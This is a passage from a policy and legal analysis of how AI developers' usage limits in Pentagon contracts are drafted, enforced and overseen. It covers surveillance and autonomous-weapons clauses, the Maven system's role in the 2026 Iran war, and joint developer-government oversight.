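Anthropic's offer of some flexibility also caused trouble. According to a declaration by Emil Michael, the company's leaders said at a meeting on 4 December 2025 that the Department could call them in real time to seek an exception to a red line. In his memorandum against the company, Michael described this as Anthropic claiming "an approval role in the operational decision chain". The district court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any restriction on that chain apart from its usage policies. Still, an officer would have reason to dislike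 the offer. Commanders at least know in advance which tools a ban with no exceptions rules out, whereas Anthropic's decision on an exception might have varied with who took the call.

### Limits that refer to existing law

Most of the limits in OpenAI's February text forbid only what other rules already forbid. The clause on intelligence work requires the Department to handle private information in line with the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches, and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978. It also cites the National Security Act of 1947, Executive Order 12333 on intelligence activities, and the Department's own directives. A separate sentence rules out domestic law enforcement except where the Posse Comitatus Act, which restricts the use of the military as police, "and other applicable law" allow it.

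The Department had to obey all these rules anyway. The contract also makes an illegal use a breach, and OpenAI says it could then terminate the agreement. That gives the company a say it would otherwise lack, but it does not forbid any lawful use.

Government lawyers are the first to interpret these limits, and Tillipman argues that they are often the only people able to do so when it matters. The president can also replace an executive order, and the Pentagon can rewrite its own directives, but only Congress can amend the 1978 act. Courts can correct a mistaken interpretation, but only if somebody sues, and people rarely sue over an analysis of their data they don't know about.

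The published text is also narrower than OpenAI's description of it. One of the company's three red lines is "No use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems", with no exceptions. The contract forbids the Department from using the model to "independently direct" such weapons only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", so the clause's scope depends on those rules. Its ban on automating other high-stakes decisions likewise covers only decisions that already need a human's approval.

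### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main policy is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. For example, a missile that homes in on a ship a sailor selected is semi-autonomous, while a drone that searches an area and selects which radar to attack is autonomous.

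The directive allows autonomous weapons but requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", without specifying what level is appropriate. The weapons must also pass realistic tests, and their operators must be trained. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before the military fields them. Some types are exempt, including supervised systems that defend bases and ships against attacks too fast or numerous for people to handle. The deputy secretary can also waive the reviews in cases of urgent military need.

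The Pentagon first issued the directive in 2012 and revised it on 25 January 2023. OpenAI's contract cites the 2023 version, so that version was presumably still current in February 2026.

Three invented cases show what OpenAI's clause adds:

- A unit connects the model to a drone and lets it choose targets, but nobody has put the drone through the required senior review. This violates Department policy and very probably the contract.
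- A missile system's approval depends on an operator choosing each target. To save time, the unit lets the model choose instead. This too looks like a breach, because the model has taken over a decision that the policy reserves for a person.
- An autonomous drone has passed both reviews. Its approved design lets it choose targets within an area and period set by a commander. The directive does not require a person to control each strike, so the clause does not seem to stop the model from directing the drone.

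Most people who worry about autonomous weapons have the third case in mind. OpenAI is confident that it cannot happen, mainly because its models run only in the cloud and, OpenAI says, fully autonomous weapons would need a model on the device. That safeguard is technical, and the published contract language would not be enough on its own to prevent this case.

The contract also uses the term "human control", while the directive uses "human judgment". A government lawyer could argue that the directive never requires human control, so the clause has nothing to enforce. OpenAI could reply that the parties cited the directive in the next sentence and must have meant it to matter. OpenAI's reading is more natural, but the parties could have avoided the argument by defining "human control".

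None of this prevents the Department from using OpenAI's model to suggest targets to a person, because the model would not be directing a weapon independently. The reported Google clause does mention target selection, but allows it with appropriate human oversight.

### Freezing the law at a date

If a limit refers to a policy that the Pentagon can rewrite, the Pentagon can loosen the limit without amending the contract. The parties can prevent this by tying the limit to the policy as it stood on a particular date. Suppose the Pentagon replaced Directive 3000.09 with a version that required no senior review. Using a drone that had not been reviewed would then be allowed under a contract that simply cited Pentagon policy, but it would still breach a contract tied to the 2023 text.

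OpenAI says its contract works in this second way and refers to the laws and policies on surveillance and autonomous weapons "as they exist today". Its published extracts only partly support this. The only dated reference is to Directive 3000.09, in the sentence about testing. The ban on directing weapons refers to "Department policy" with no date. The years 1947 and 1978 identify the two statutes, which Congress has amended many times, and do not limit the references to the original wording. Another part of the contract may contain a general freeze, but as Tillipman points out, the public cannot judge how it works without the full agreement.

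A freeze also fixes only the wording of a law. If government lawyers reinterpreted an unchanged statute, they could say they were still following the law as it stood in February 2026. OpenAI would be better able to dispute that claim if the contract also recorded how both sides understood the law on that date.

### Qualifiers

The March additions to OpenAI's agreement forbid the Department from using the system "intentionally" for domestic surveillance of "U.S. persons and nationals". They also state that "the Department understands" this limit to cover deliberate tracking or monitoring, including with purchased personal information. Tillipman argues that OpenAI's agreement leaves interpretation to the government. That is true of the February text, but the government would have some difficulty abandoning the interpretation it put in writing in March.

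Tillipman's criticism of "intentionally" is stronger. She asks whether the ban covers only an analyst who sets out to monitor Americans, or also one whose broader task produces information about particular Americans as a by-product. Under the contract, the answer would depend on how the analyst and their supervisor described the task. The sentence about the Department's understanding does not help, because it too covers only "deliberate" tracking. Tillipman also notes that the opening words, "consistent with applicable laws", might either reinforce the ban or make it conditional on what those laws require.

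Google's agreement with the Pentagon reportedly uses weaker wording. According to eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’*, which quotes The Information, the parties agree that the Pentagon "should not" use the system for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control". American contract drafters normally write "shall" or "must" to impose a duty, so a court could easily read "should" as advice. The agreement also reportedly denies Google any right to "control or veto lawful government operational decision-making" and requires it to help adjust safety settings and filters at the government's request. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) reports that Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, called the limits "aspirational language with no legal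 restrictions".

It is also unclear what the words about human oversight apply to. If they apply only to weapons, the clause disapproves of all domestic mass surveillance. If they also apply to surveillance, the clause accepts mass surveillance with appropriate oversight. Google's public statement, quoted by Axios, uses the same word order and has the same ambiguity. The parties could have avoided the ambiguity by addressing weapons and surveillance in separate sentences.

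Some qualifiers protect the contractor. GSA's final clause requires only "reasonable efforts" to make a model accurate and objective. It also requires the contractor to report a change within seven days if the change is material and materially weakens the model's safeguards or performance, as Will explains. The contractor will usually learn of a change first, so it decides first whether the change is material.

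### An analyst buys location data

Many phone apps record where their users go, and data brokers buy and sell the records. A typical record contains a code for the device, a time and a position, but no name. The phone's owner is often easy to identify from where the phone is at night.

Suppose a Pentagon analyst buys these records for an American city and asks a model to find patterns in them. Whether this is lawful is open to argument. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the police generally need a warrant to get a person's past location records from a phone company. In 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency told a senator that it did not think the ruling required a warrant for data it could buy. If the Department's lawyers take the same view of this purchase, an "any lawful use" clause permits the analysis.

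Under the other clauses, the answer depends on what the analyst asks for. The table gives the most likely reading of each text, assuming the purchase is lawful.

| Request | Anthropic's policy | OpenAI, February text | OpenAI, with March additions | Google, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find every phone that regularly passes a naval base and work out where its owner lives | Probably forbidden | Unclear | Forbidden | Discouraged, unless human oversight is enough |
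| Find phones that repeatedly meet a known foreign spy's phone | Probably allowed | Allowed | Disputable | Probably allowed |
| Count the phones passing through a port each hour | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

The naval base request would probably trace thousands of people who are not suspected of anything, so it fits most ideas of mass surveillance. OpenAI's February text forbids "unconstrained monitoring" of private information. The Department could reply that commercially available data is not private, or that a search around one base is not unconstrained. The March additions make a real difference here. They mention commercially acquired information, which rules out the first reply, and they do not contain the word "unconstrained", on which the second reply depends. The Department also could not rely on the word "intentionally", because the analyst is tracking people on purpose.

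The word "intentionally" matters in the request about the spy. The analyst's target is foreign, but the model may return a list of Americans who happen to use the same gym. The Department could call these results incidental. OpenAI could answer that anyone searching an American city's location data should expect to find Americans. Tillipman suggests that a contract could define domestic surveillance to include foreseeable by-products, or require special handling whenever the model's output identifies an American.

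Even the naval base request is less straightforward than it appears in the table. OpenAI's ban protects "U.S. persons and nationals", which includes citizens and permanent residents but not tourists, and the location records do not show anyone's nationality. An analyst could obey the ban by treating everyone in the city as protected, but the published text does not require this.

The terms also depend on the analyst's employer. According to OpenAI, the Department has affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, will not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement. That would exclude some of the people most likely to make such requests, although the affirmation is not in the contract language that OpenAI published. Different terms would apply to an analyst at a civilian agency. GSA's March draft would have barred a supplier from blocking the request on policy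 grounds. Under the June draft, the agency would have had to show that the analysis fell within the work it had ordered.

### Who should set the limits?

The government's main argument is about accountability. Voters choose the president, who appoints the defence secretary, and Congress can question them and cut their budgets, whereas nobody elected the heads of AI companies. Hegseth wrote that the president and the American people would decide the future of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". Some critics of military AI share the concern. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, told The Intercept that it was worrying for private corporations to make decisions about warfare that are ultimately the responsibility of states.

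The argument is weaker when the government exercises its power out of public view. Under an "any lawful use" term, officials decide what the law allows, often in classified settings, and the public doesn't see the decision or most of the contract. A published red line is open to more scrutiny, even though a company wrote it.

The government also needs to know that its tools will work when it uses them. Michael warned that giving Anthropic an approval role would create serious operational risk, and Hegseth told the company that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over the Department. This is a good argument against exceptions granted by telephone, but a less convincing one against a fixed ban, because officers can plan to use another tool for the forbidden task. Vague limits make planning harder than a fixed ban does, because an officer cannot tell in advance whether human oversight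 will count as "appropriate".

Developers argue that they know their models' weaknesses better than their customers do. In an email of 15 January, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Department that the proposed limits "arise from our understanding of how these particular models behave", not from second-guessing the Department's expertise in running operations. Anthropic believed that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably and that, in surveillance, it might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable", according to an account the government did not dispute.

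The argument that the technology is unready supports a temporary ban better than a permanent one, because Anthropic could no longer make it if a later model passed demanding tests of target selection. The Department can also run its own tests, and it knows far more than Anthropic about weapons and the conditions in which it would use them.

Anthropic's other argument about surveillance applies even when the model makes no mistakes, and it becomes stronger as models improve. Amodei wrote that AI changes what is possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address". For example, when it took a team of people weeks to follow one suspect, the labor required protected everyone else. A model that can go through a whole city's location data in an afternoon removes that protection, even if every step is legal.

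It shows that the law has a gap, but not that a company should fill it. Anthropic can change its policy whenever it likes, and its limits bind only its own customers. A law would cover every supplier, which is why Tillipman wants Congress and the courts to settle these questions. Congress had made little progress by late April 2026, when Axios reported that outside groups hoped it would add safeguards on military AI to the annual defence policy bill. Until Congress acts, a developer that sees such a gap can ask for a contractual limit or decline to sell, and the government can buy from someone else.

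## Can a developer enforce written limits after handing over a model?

To enforce a limit, a developer has to find out that a customer has broken it, stop the forbidden use and obtain a remedy for the breach. Anthropic could do very little of this with Claude Gov. OpenAI has more technical control over its models, though probably less than it suggests, and legal remedies are slow for both companies.

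### Finding out about a breach

The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that detect harmful activity in real time and sometimes interrupt it, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. With Claude Gov, Anthropic cannot see even the risk scores assigned to prompts. If an analyst used the model to compile files on American protesters, every prompt might receive a high score without Anthropic knowing.

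The company would have to hear of the breach from a journalist, a whistle-blower or a contractor. Even asking a question can count against the company, as it did in the episode Emil Michael complained about. An Anthropic executive, unnamed in the court record, had commented on Claude's role in an operation to one of the Department's software suppliers. The record doesn't show whether the executive was worried about Claude's competence, the law or something else. Anthropic took no known action to stop the use, and Dario Amodei told the Department that the company had no objection to it. Michael still listed the episode among his reasons for calling Anthropic a supply chain risk, which may make other developers hesitate to ask such questions.

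OpenAI says its cloud deployment lets it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines. This is plausible for surveillance, because much of the evidence is in the request. A classifier could flag a prompt that asks the model to work out where the owners of 5,000 American phones live. OpenAI has not explained publicly who would receive such a flag, or what they could do with it if the work was classified.

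Limits on weapons are harder to check. Suppose an officer asks the model to rank 40 sites by military value. The prompt looks the same whether the officer then studies each site for an hour or sends the list straight to a weapon. Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* quotes a source who told The Verge, a technology news site, that OpenAI's classifiers could not confirm that a person had reviewed the model's choice of target before a strike. The source is anonymous, but the argument doesn't depend on inside knowledge.

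### Stopping a forbidden use

Anthropic's part in deploying Claude Gov ends when it supplies the model to the Department or a prime contractor. Before then, it can train the model to refuse certain requests, although the Department can test the model and decline to use it. Afterwards, Anthropic can withhold the next version, which puts some pressure on a customer that wants newer models, but the old one keeps running.

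OpenAI runs the safety stack, the technical safeguards around the model, so it can block a single request without interrupting the rest of the service.

OpenAI's claim that fully autonomous weapons would need a model on the device, or the "edge", makes some sense, because a drone that needs a distant data centre to make every decision is useless once an enemy jams the connection.

A drone doesn't need a large model for every decision. Transformer describes the Bumblebee, a drone used in Ukraine that can carry out the rest of an attack by itself once a person has selected the target. If a language model in a data centre replaced that person, the combined system would select and attack targets without an operator, even with no language model on board. The connection would have to work only long enough to send the target. Drones of the kind already flying in Ukraine often divide the work in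 a similar way, with a small vision model on the device and other computing in the cloud.

Anthropic also rejected OpenAI's reasoning, according to reporting in The Atlantic quoted by Transformer. The magazine described the difference between cloud and edge as "less a wall and more of a gradient", since networks of drones can include cloud data centres. Anthropic is a competitor with its own dispute to win, but it seems to be right on this point. Cloud-only deployment prevents a drone from carrying OpenAI's model into a place with no connection, but the model could still choose what a connected drone attacks.

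OpenAI's case rests on its contract, existing law and its security-cleared staff as well as the cloud. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "human responsibility for the use of force", wording that Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* found close to existing Pentagon policy. A commander can be responsible for a strike without having examined the target, so this promise doesn't ensure that anyone examines it either.

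### When a safeguard blocks a lawful request

OpenAI's agreement lets the Department use the system for "all lawful purposes", but OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over its safety stack. Tillipman asks which provision takes precedence if the stack blocks a lawful use, a question the published terms leave open.

OpenAI could argue that its safety stack is one of the "well-established safety and oversight protocols" to which the permission is subject. It could also say that permission to use a system is not a promise that the system will do everything the user asks. The government could answer that the same sentence mentions "operational requirements", and that a permission is worth little if the supplier can cancel it with a software update. Both readings are reasonable, so it would have been better to settle the matter in the text.

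Hegseth's demand for models free from usage policy constraints suggests the Department would answer no. The Verge's source claimed that OpenAI's classifiers would not be allowed to block an action the government had judged legal. OpenAI's public account contradicts this, but Altman sounded less certain in a meeting with staff. He told them "You do not get to make operational decisions", according to Tillipman, and hoped the government would want OpenAI's models "even if our safety stack annoys them".

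Until someone resolves the question, the party that runs the software has the advantage. The Department can act on its own interpretation when it uses Claude Gov, even if Anthropic objects. If OpenAI's system blocks a request, the request stays blocked during the dispute, and the Department can press OpenAI to lift the block or take the work to another supplier. The parties could instead agree in advance that an officer of a certain rank may override a block, provided that the system records the reason and OpenAI's cleared staff can read it. OpenAI would lose its veto but would still learn about overrides.

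### What the law offers afterwards

A developer that discovers a breach usually can't stop work at once under a standard federal contract. Trope's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* quotes the disputes clause that Pentagon contracts under the standard rules must contain. The contractor must "proceed diligently with performance of this contract" until the dispute is over. The contractor takes its claim to the contracting officer, whose decision is final unless the contractor appeals in time. Trope notes that commercial contracts seldom require a supplier to keep working during a dispute with its customer.

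The basic clause covers disputes "arising under the contract", which Defense Acquisition Magazine (2025) explains as those that another clause of the contract could resolve, such as one on terminations or changes. A developer might argue that a dispute over a forbidden use of its model falls outside this clause, so it may stop performing. However, Pentagon purchasing rules provide for a broader duty to keep performing, which also covers disputes merely related to the contract, when the contracting officer finds continued performance vital to national security. An officer could easily make that finding about a model in use during a war.

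Stopping work anyway would probably put the developer itself in breach. It would also damage the developer's record, because officials write a performance report on each contractor at least once a year and consult these reports when awarding later contracts.

The usual remedy for breach of contract is money, but it is unclear how much a developer could claim. Damages normally compensate a party for its own loss. If an agency pays for a model and then uses it to monitor Americans unlawfully, the developer has received its fee and may have lost only some of its reputation. The people under surveillance are harmed, but they are not parties to the contract.

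These rules do not apply to other transaction agreements. Morrison Foerster's *DoD Issues Updated Other Transactions (OT) Guide* (2023) reports that such agreements accounted for more than $37 billion in defence spending from 2019 through 2021. Tillipman reads the Department of Defense's *Other Transactions Guide* (2023) as exempting them from the Contract Disputes Act, the statute behind the standard procedure. A developer with enough bargaining power could therefore negotiate a right to suspend its service within hours of a suspected breach, but a developer that did not ask for a disputes procedure might not have one.

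If the model reaches the Pentagon through an integrator such as Palantir, the developer's contract for that use is with the integrator. The developer could stop supplying Palantir if their agreement allowed it, but Palantir might still owe the government a working system. The developer would ordinarily have no direct contractual claim against an agency that misused the model.

| Route to the Pentagon | Must the developer keep working during a dispute? | Likely remedy |
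|---|---|---|
| Standard federal contract | Usually yes | Money from the government, after a claim and perhaps an appeal |
| Other transaction agreement | Only if the agreement requires it | Whatever the parties negotiated |
| Agreement with an integrator | Depends on the commercial terms | A claim against the integrator |

OpenAI says it could terminate its agreement over a breach "as with any contract", but standard federal contracts generally require the contractor to keep working, while allowing the government to terminate for its own convenience. OpenAI's agreement may let it terminate over a breach, but the company has not disclosed which type of agreement it signed.

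Google faced a milder version of this problem with Project Maven, the Pentagon programme that led to the Maven Smart System. Google was building software to identify objects in drone footage. More than 3,000 of its employees signed a letter asking it to cancel the contract, but management refused. Trope, who has not seen the contract because it isn't public, thinks Google probably had no right to cancel. Google finished the work, declined to seek the next contract, and later won other defence and intelligence business. Declining to renew is the safest form of exit for a developer, but it doesn't stop a breach during the current contract.

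### Do these remedies come too late?

Tillipman argues that by the time a developer terminates a contract, the customer has already used the model for the forbidden purpose, and a formal dispute can take months or years longer. Termination also withdraws the whole system, a drastic response to a single misuse by one office. Tillipman considers technical safeguards potentially the most meaningful protection in OpenAI's agreement, because only they can stop misuse as it happens.

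Anthropic might not be able to terminate the contract. The Washington Post reported, in an account Tillipman cites, that commanders had become so dependent on Claude that the administration would use "government powers" to keep it if Anthropic told them to stop using it. Hegseth had already threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act, under which the government would try to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without its restrictions. Anthropic also cannot shut down a deployed model, so ending the contract would not stop the military from using Claude.

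Late remedies can still deter. Under most contracts, people keep their promises partly because they expect trouble if they don't. An agency that relied on a model would have reason to avoid a dispute that might make it lose access to the next version. But deterrence depends on the chance of discovery, which is small with Claude Gov, and on the penalty, which for a government agency might be a modest payment from public funds several years later. Tillipman's conclusion seems right for uses that happen in secret and cannot be undone. It is less persuasive for a long-running programme that many contractors know about, where termination could at least prevent further misuse.

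### The Maven system in the Iran war

Lethal strikes cannot be undone, and the 2026 war with Iran has shown how quickly a military can now plan them. The United States and Israel began the war on 28 February. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior American officials, the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify priority targets and help choose the weapons. American forces struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to a Washington Post figure cited in Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026). After a month the total had reached 13,000, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026).

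A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, but each review could have taken longer because many people can work at once. Fifty reviewers working in parallel around the clock would have 72 minutes for each target, and ten would have about 14. If two people had to examine every target, the fifty would have 36 minutes. Planners may also have reviewed many of the first day's targets before the war, so the true time per target could be much longer.

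Any of these arrangements would satisfy a clause that requires only human approval, and so would a single officer approving a target every 86 seconds. The clause means little unless the parties also know how many reviewers there are and what each must check. The average time per target, in minutes, is 1,440 times the number of reviewers on duty, divided by the number of targets a day. A contract that guaranteed an hour for each of 1,000 targets a day would need 42 reviewers on duty at all times, or about 125 people in eight-hour shifts. The Pentagon would probably regard such a term as interference in its operations, but without something like it a developer cannot tell what "human approval" involves.

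Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that the time operators had to review targets was "exceedingly small". Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the Pentagon office that rewrote Directive 3000.09, thinks generals who trust their dashboards too much are a greater risk than killer drones, according to ChinaTalk's summary in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*.

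### What did Claude do?

Claude was part of Maven when the war began, less than a day after Hegseth announced that he was designating Anthropic a supply chain risk. Accounts of its role differ. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* states that Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude "does not directly create targets" but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest.

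The two descriptions may partly reflect different uses of the word "target". One official might call a building that software picks out a point of interest, while another might call it a proposed target. The Decoder's figure also matches the number of targets American forces struck, so The Decoder may have confused suggestions with strikes. Anthropic has no records of its own that could settle the matter.

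### The Minab school strike

On the first day of the war, missiles hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Counts of the dead range from 156 (O'Connor) to at least 175 (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). A United Nations fact-finding mission counted 157, including 123 children, and attributed the strike to two American cruise missiles. The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. The Pentagon had not released its own findings by 26 November.

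Reports based mostly on unnamed officials agree that the military's information was out of date. A preliminary American inquiry traced the mistake to old target coding by the Defense Intelligence Agency, according to Just Security. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation, which reported that military records still labelled the school a Revolutionary Guard facility and that Maven included the site in its recommendations. Bloomberg's sources said that some staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much and that specialists in preventing civilian harm had not assessed the site.

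People had several chances to catch the mistake. Years earlier, an analyst had noticed changes at the site, but the note went unseen in unconnected systems, according to a Los Angeles Times report cited by The Decoder. Three sources told CNN that officials, for the sake of "expediency", ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The warnings were in the Pentagon's target-development software.

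Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reaches the conclusion in its title. Satellite pictures showed new walls and a separate entrance, but reviewers who did not compare them with older pictures had little reason to doubt the label. Semafor's conclusion is compatible with Bloomberg's account, because the false label came from people and Maven passed it on faster than older methods would have. Semafor says the system condenses hours or days of work into minutes, and some of the time saved might otherwise have gone into checking. It is still unknown whether Claude had any part in recommending the school.

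Better enforcement by a developer would probably not have prevented the strike. If a person approved it, as Bloomberg's account implies and the retired general David Petraeus believes, the strike did not clearly breach either Anthropic's ban on lethal autonomous warfare or OpenAI's clause on directing weapons. Even a developer that could read every prompt might have seen only a site labeled as military. The missing safeguard was a fresh review of the evidence, which the Department was in the best position to provide.

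A contract could still help by requiring a different product. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm in AI tools, "so they don't get them". The Pentagon could require its integrator to hold back any target whose record is older than a set age until a named person has checked it against current images. That would slow the work, and commanders would sometimes object. But another warning that people can dismiss would add little if CNN's sources are right that the software already displayed warnings and officials went ahead anyway.

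### The government's fear of dependence

The government also worries about control, because a supplier might withdraw a model the military has come to need. Anthropic had no means of switching Claude off during an operation, which Michael feared it might do. That fear makes more sense for a cloud service whose supplier runs the safeguards, since the control that lets OpenAI block a forbidden use could also let it block a permitted one. Tillipman suggests that the Department accepted OpenAI's structure because it removes the risk of a shutdown during an operation. The contract's deference to the government may make OpenAI less willing to interrupt the service, but the design seems to give it more ability to do so than Anthropic had.

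Replacing a model is slow even when nobody switches it off. On 5 March the Department gave its offices 180 days, until 1 September, to remove Anthropic's products, but the move on classified systems was still unfinished on 10 September. Court orders may have affected the pace. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help with a handover, and an uncooperative supplier could presumably have made it harder.

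The Pentagon has had this problem with aircraft. Trope cites a 2006 report by congressional auditors, who found that the armed services had fewer options for maintaining systems including the C-17 and F-22 because they lacked rights to the technical data they needed. In August 2025 the Pentagon issued guidance on obtaining the rights it needs to use, repair and upgrade AI systems. Legal rights would help less with a model such as Claude, because the Pentagon would also need the experts and computing power to retrain it.

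A different answer is to make models easy to replace. In *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, Wei and Shu (2026) argue that a supplier can shape military decisions without intending to. The supplier's restrictions and updates change what the model will do, and its ability to withdraw gives it bargaining power. Officers may be unable to find out why a model refused a request, and they may get used to working within the model's limits. Wei and Shu propose that the state own a layer of software between its staff and the models. This layer would send each task to a suitable model, apply the state's own limits, require human authorisation and keep the logs. All models would return answers in a common format. The state could also hold a model at a fixed version and switch to a fallback if a supplier withdrew.

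The proposal is conceptual and no experiment supports it, and Wei and Shu don't disclose how their own design works internally. A common format doesn't make two models equivalent, so an agency could rely on its spare model in an emergency only if it kept testing it on current work and paying for it.

Under this design, the developer would also lose control of refusals and logs, and so lose the technical control that Tillipman finds most promising. Fixing the version is a more limited measure that both sides might accept. The developer would keep its safeguards but could not change them during an operation without notice. OpenAI would have to give up some of its freedom to choose when to update classifiers.

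Buying from several companies is simpler, and the Pentagon already does it. Sullivan (2026), in *Military AI as ‘Abnormal’ Technology*, notes that the four agreements of July 2025 protect the military if any one supplier fails. They also weaken each supplier's threat to leave. Hegseth told Anthropic in February that the Department had "many other vendors to choose from". Altman predicted that at least one competitor, probably xAI, would in effect tell the government "We'll do whatever you want."

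A developer's limits are easier to enforce if its competitors insist on the same ones. OpenAI says it asked the Pentagon to offer OpenAI's terms to every AI company, which could have created a common minimum. But one capable supplier without those limits would be enough to undo that minimum, and the Pentagon has a strong incentive to look for one.

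## How does joint oversight between developers and government work?

Joint oversight can work earlier than legal remedies because it puts the developer and the customer in contact while they can still prevent misuse. Since 2024, developers have set up or announced four forms of it with the American government. One of them, testing new models, also exists in Britain. Only the testing and a classifier for nuclear topics have produced published results, and neither covers how a military uses a model.

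| Form | Who takes part | What they can see | What they decide | Can they stop a use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleared OpenAI staff | OpenAI engineers and safety researchers, with Pentagon users | Not public | OpenAI sets the safeguards and chooses the models | OpenAI can block requests; its engineers' own powers are not public |
| Pentagon working group | Developers, cloud providers and officials | Not public | Apparently nothing binding | Apparently not |
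| Testing agreements | Developers, with the US and British institutes | Models before and after release | Which tests to run | No |
| Nuclear classifier | Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration | The agency sees test prompts; Anthropic runs the classifier on user traffic | The agency defines the warning signs; Anthropic decides how to respond | Anthropic can, on its own service |

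### OpenAI's staff at the Pentagon

OpenAI describes its security-cleared engineers as "forward-deployed", meaning they work alongside the customer. Its cleared safety and alignment researchers will be "in the loop" and help improve the systems over time.

A researcher described as "in the loop" might read every prompt that a classifier flags, or might attend a monthly meeting. Even a researcher with a Top Secret clearance might never see the prompts from a particular operation, because American officials show classified material only to people who need it for their work.

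Fortune (2026) reported that Sam Altman told employees OpenAI would control how the technical safeguards work, which models it deploys and where. He also said that if a model refused a task, the government would not force OpenAI to make it comply. However, Jeremy Lewin, a State Department official, wrote that the contracts with OpenAI and xAI include "certain mutually agreed upon safety mechanisms", according to Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department*. If the two sides had to agree on the safeguards, OpenAI may need the Pentagon's consent to change them, which would be hard to reconcile with the "full discretion" it claims.

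OpenAI can block requests, but it has not explained whether its engineers at the Pentagon could do so or only report a problem. Suppose an engineer noticed an analyst using the model to compile files on Americans. If the work was classified, the engineer could describe it only to colleagues with the right clearance and a need to know. The company could not act on the report unless one of those colleagues had the authority to act for it. An agreement could solve this by naming a cleared executive to receive such reports, and OpenAI's may do so.

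Neither side has published any results. According to an article quoted by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Dario Amodei told Anthropic employees that the "safety layer" in OpenAI's deal was "safety theater". He was writing about a rival on the day the Pentagon turned against Anthropic, so he was hardly neutral, but without results, outsiders cannot tell whether he was wrong.

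### The working group

The working group that OpenAI announced on 2 March would bring developers and cloud providers together with the Department's policy and operational staff. OpenAI expected it to be a forum for "ongoing dialogue" on new AI capabilities, privacy and national security. It sounds like an advisory body, and the announcement does not mention access to prompts or records, or any power to stop a particular use.

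Nine months later, there appears to be no public report that the group has met. It may have met privately, since the Pentagon does not have to announce such meetings, but nobody has published an agenda, a list of members or a recommendation.

The closest documented event to joint oversight is a tabletop exercise, in which participants talk through an invented crisis, held at the Pentagon on 27 April. The U.S. Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* reports that fourteen senior cybersecurity executives, from companies including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, spent half a day with Army and Department leaders. The exercise shows that the Pentagon can bring these companies together, but it was not oversight, because its purpose was to speed up the adoption of AI agents for cyber defence.

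A working group might also struggle to get candid information from its members. The War Department now lists eight companies with agreements for its classified networks: the seven it announced in May, plus Oracle. Most compete for the same work, and few executives would volunteer their model's worst failures in front of rivals and a shared customer. The group would be better suited to setting common rules, such as what every supplier must report.

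### Testing agreements in the United States

The main American testing body is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a small centre within the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Until recently it was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk. On 5 May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, as NIST announced in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

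The centre can examine models before and after release. Developers often give it versions with reduced or removed safeguards, because a model that refuses a dangerous question may still be able to answer it. Experts from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, and the agreements allow for testing in classified settings. The centre's role is to lead unclassified evaluations focused on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.

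The agreements are voluntary. The centre can tell a developer what it found, and NIST says the agreements support "voluntary product improvements", but the centre cannot block a release. It also has no role in deciding what the Pentagon does with a model afterwards.

By May, the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. It has since stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), and in August members of Congress began asking why. Its website still features an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June. The assessment is useful to anyone considering that model but provides no information about the American models the Pentagon uses.

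In August, the White House and leading developers agreed on a separate voluntary review. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that a developer can hand over a model for up to 30 days before release. Officials from several parts of the administration then review it in a high-security environment that logs all access. The developer's employees may have limited access to the model in the meantime. The review reportedly covers closed models that are state of the art and pose a national security risk, but a person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that officials had not clearly defined either condition.

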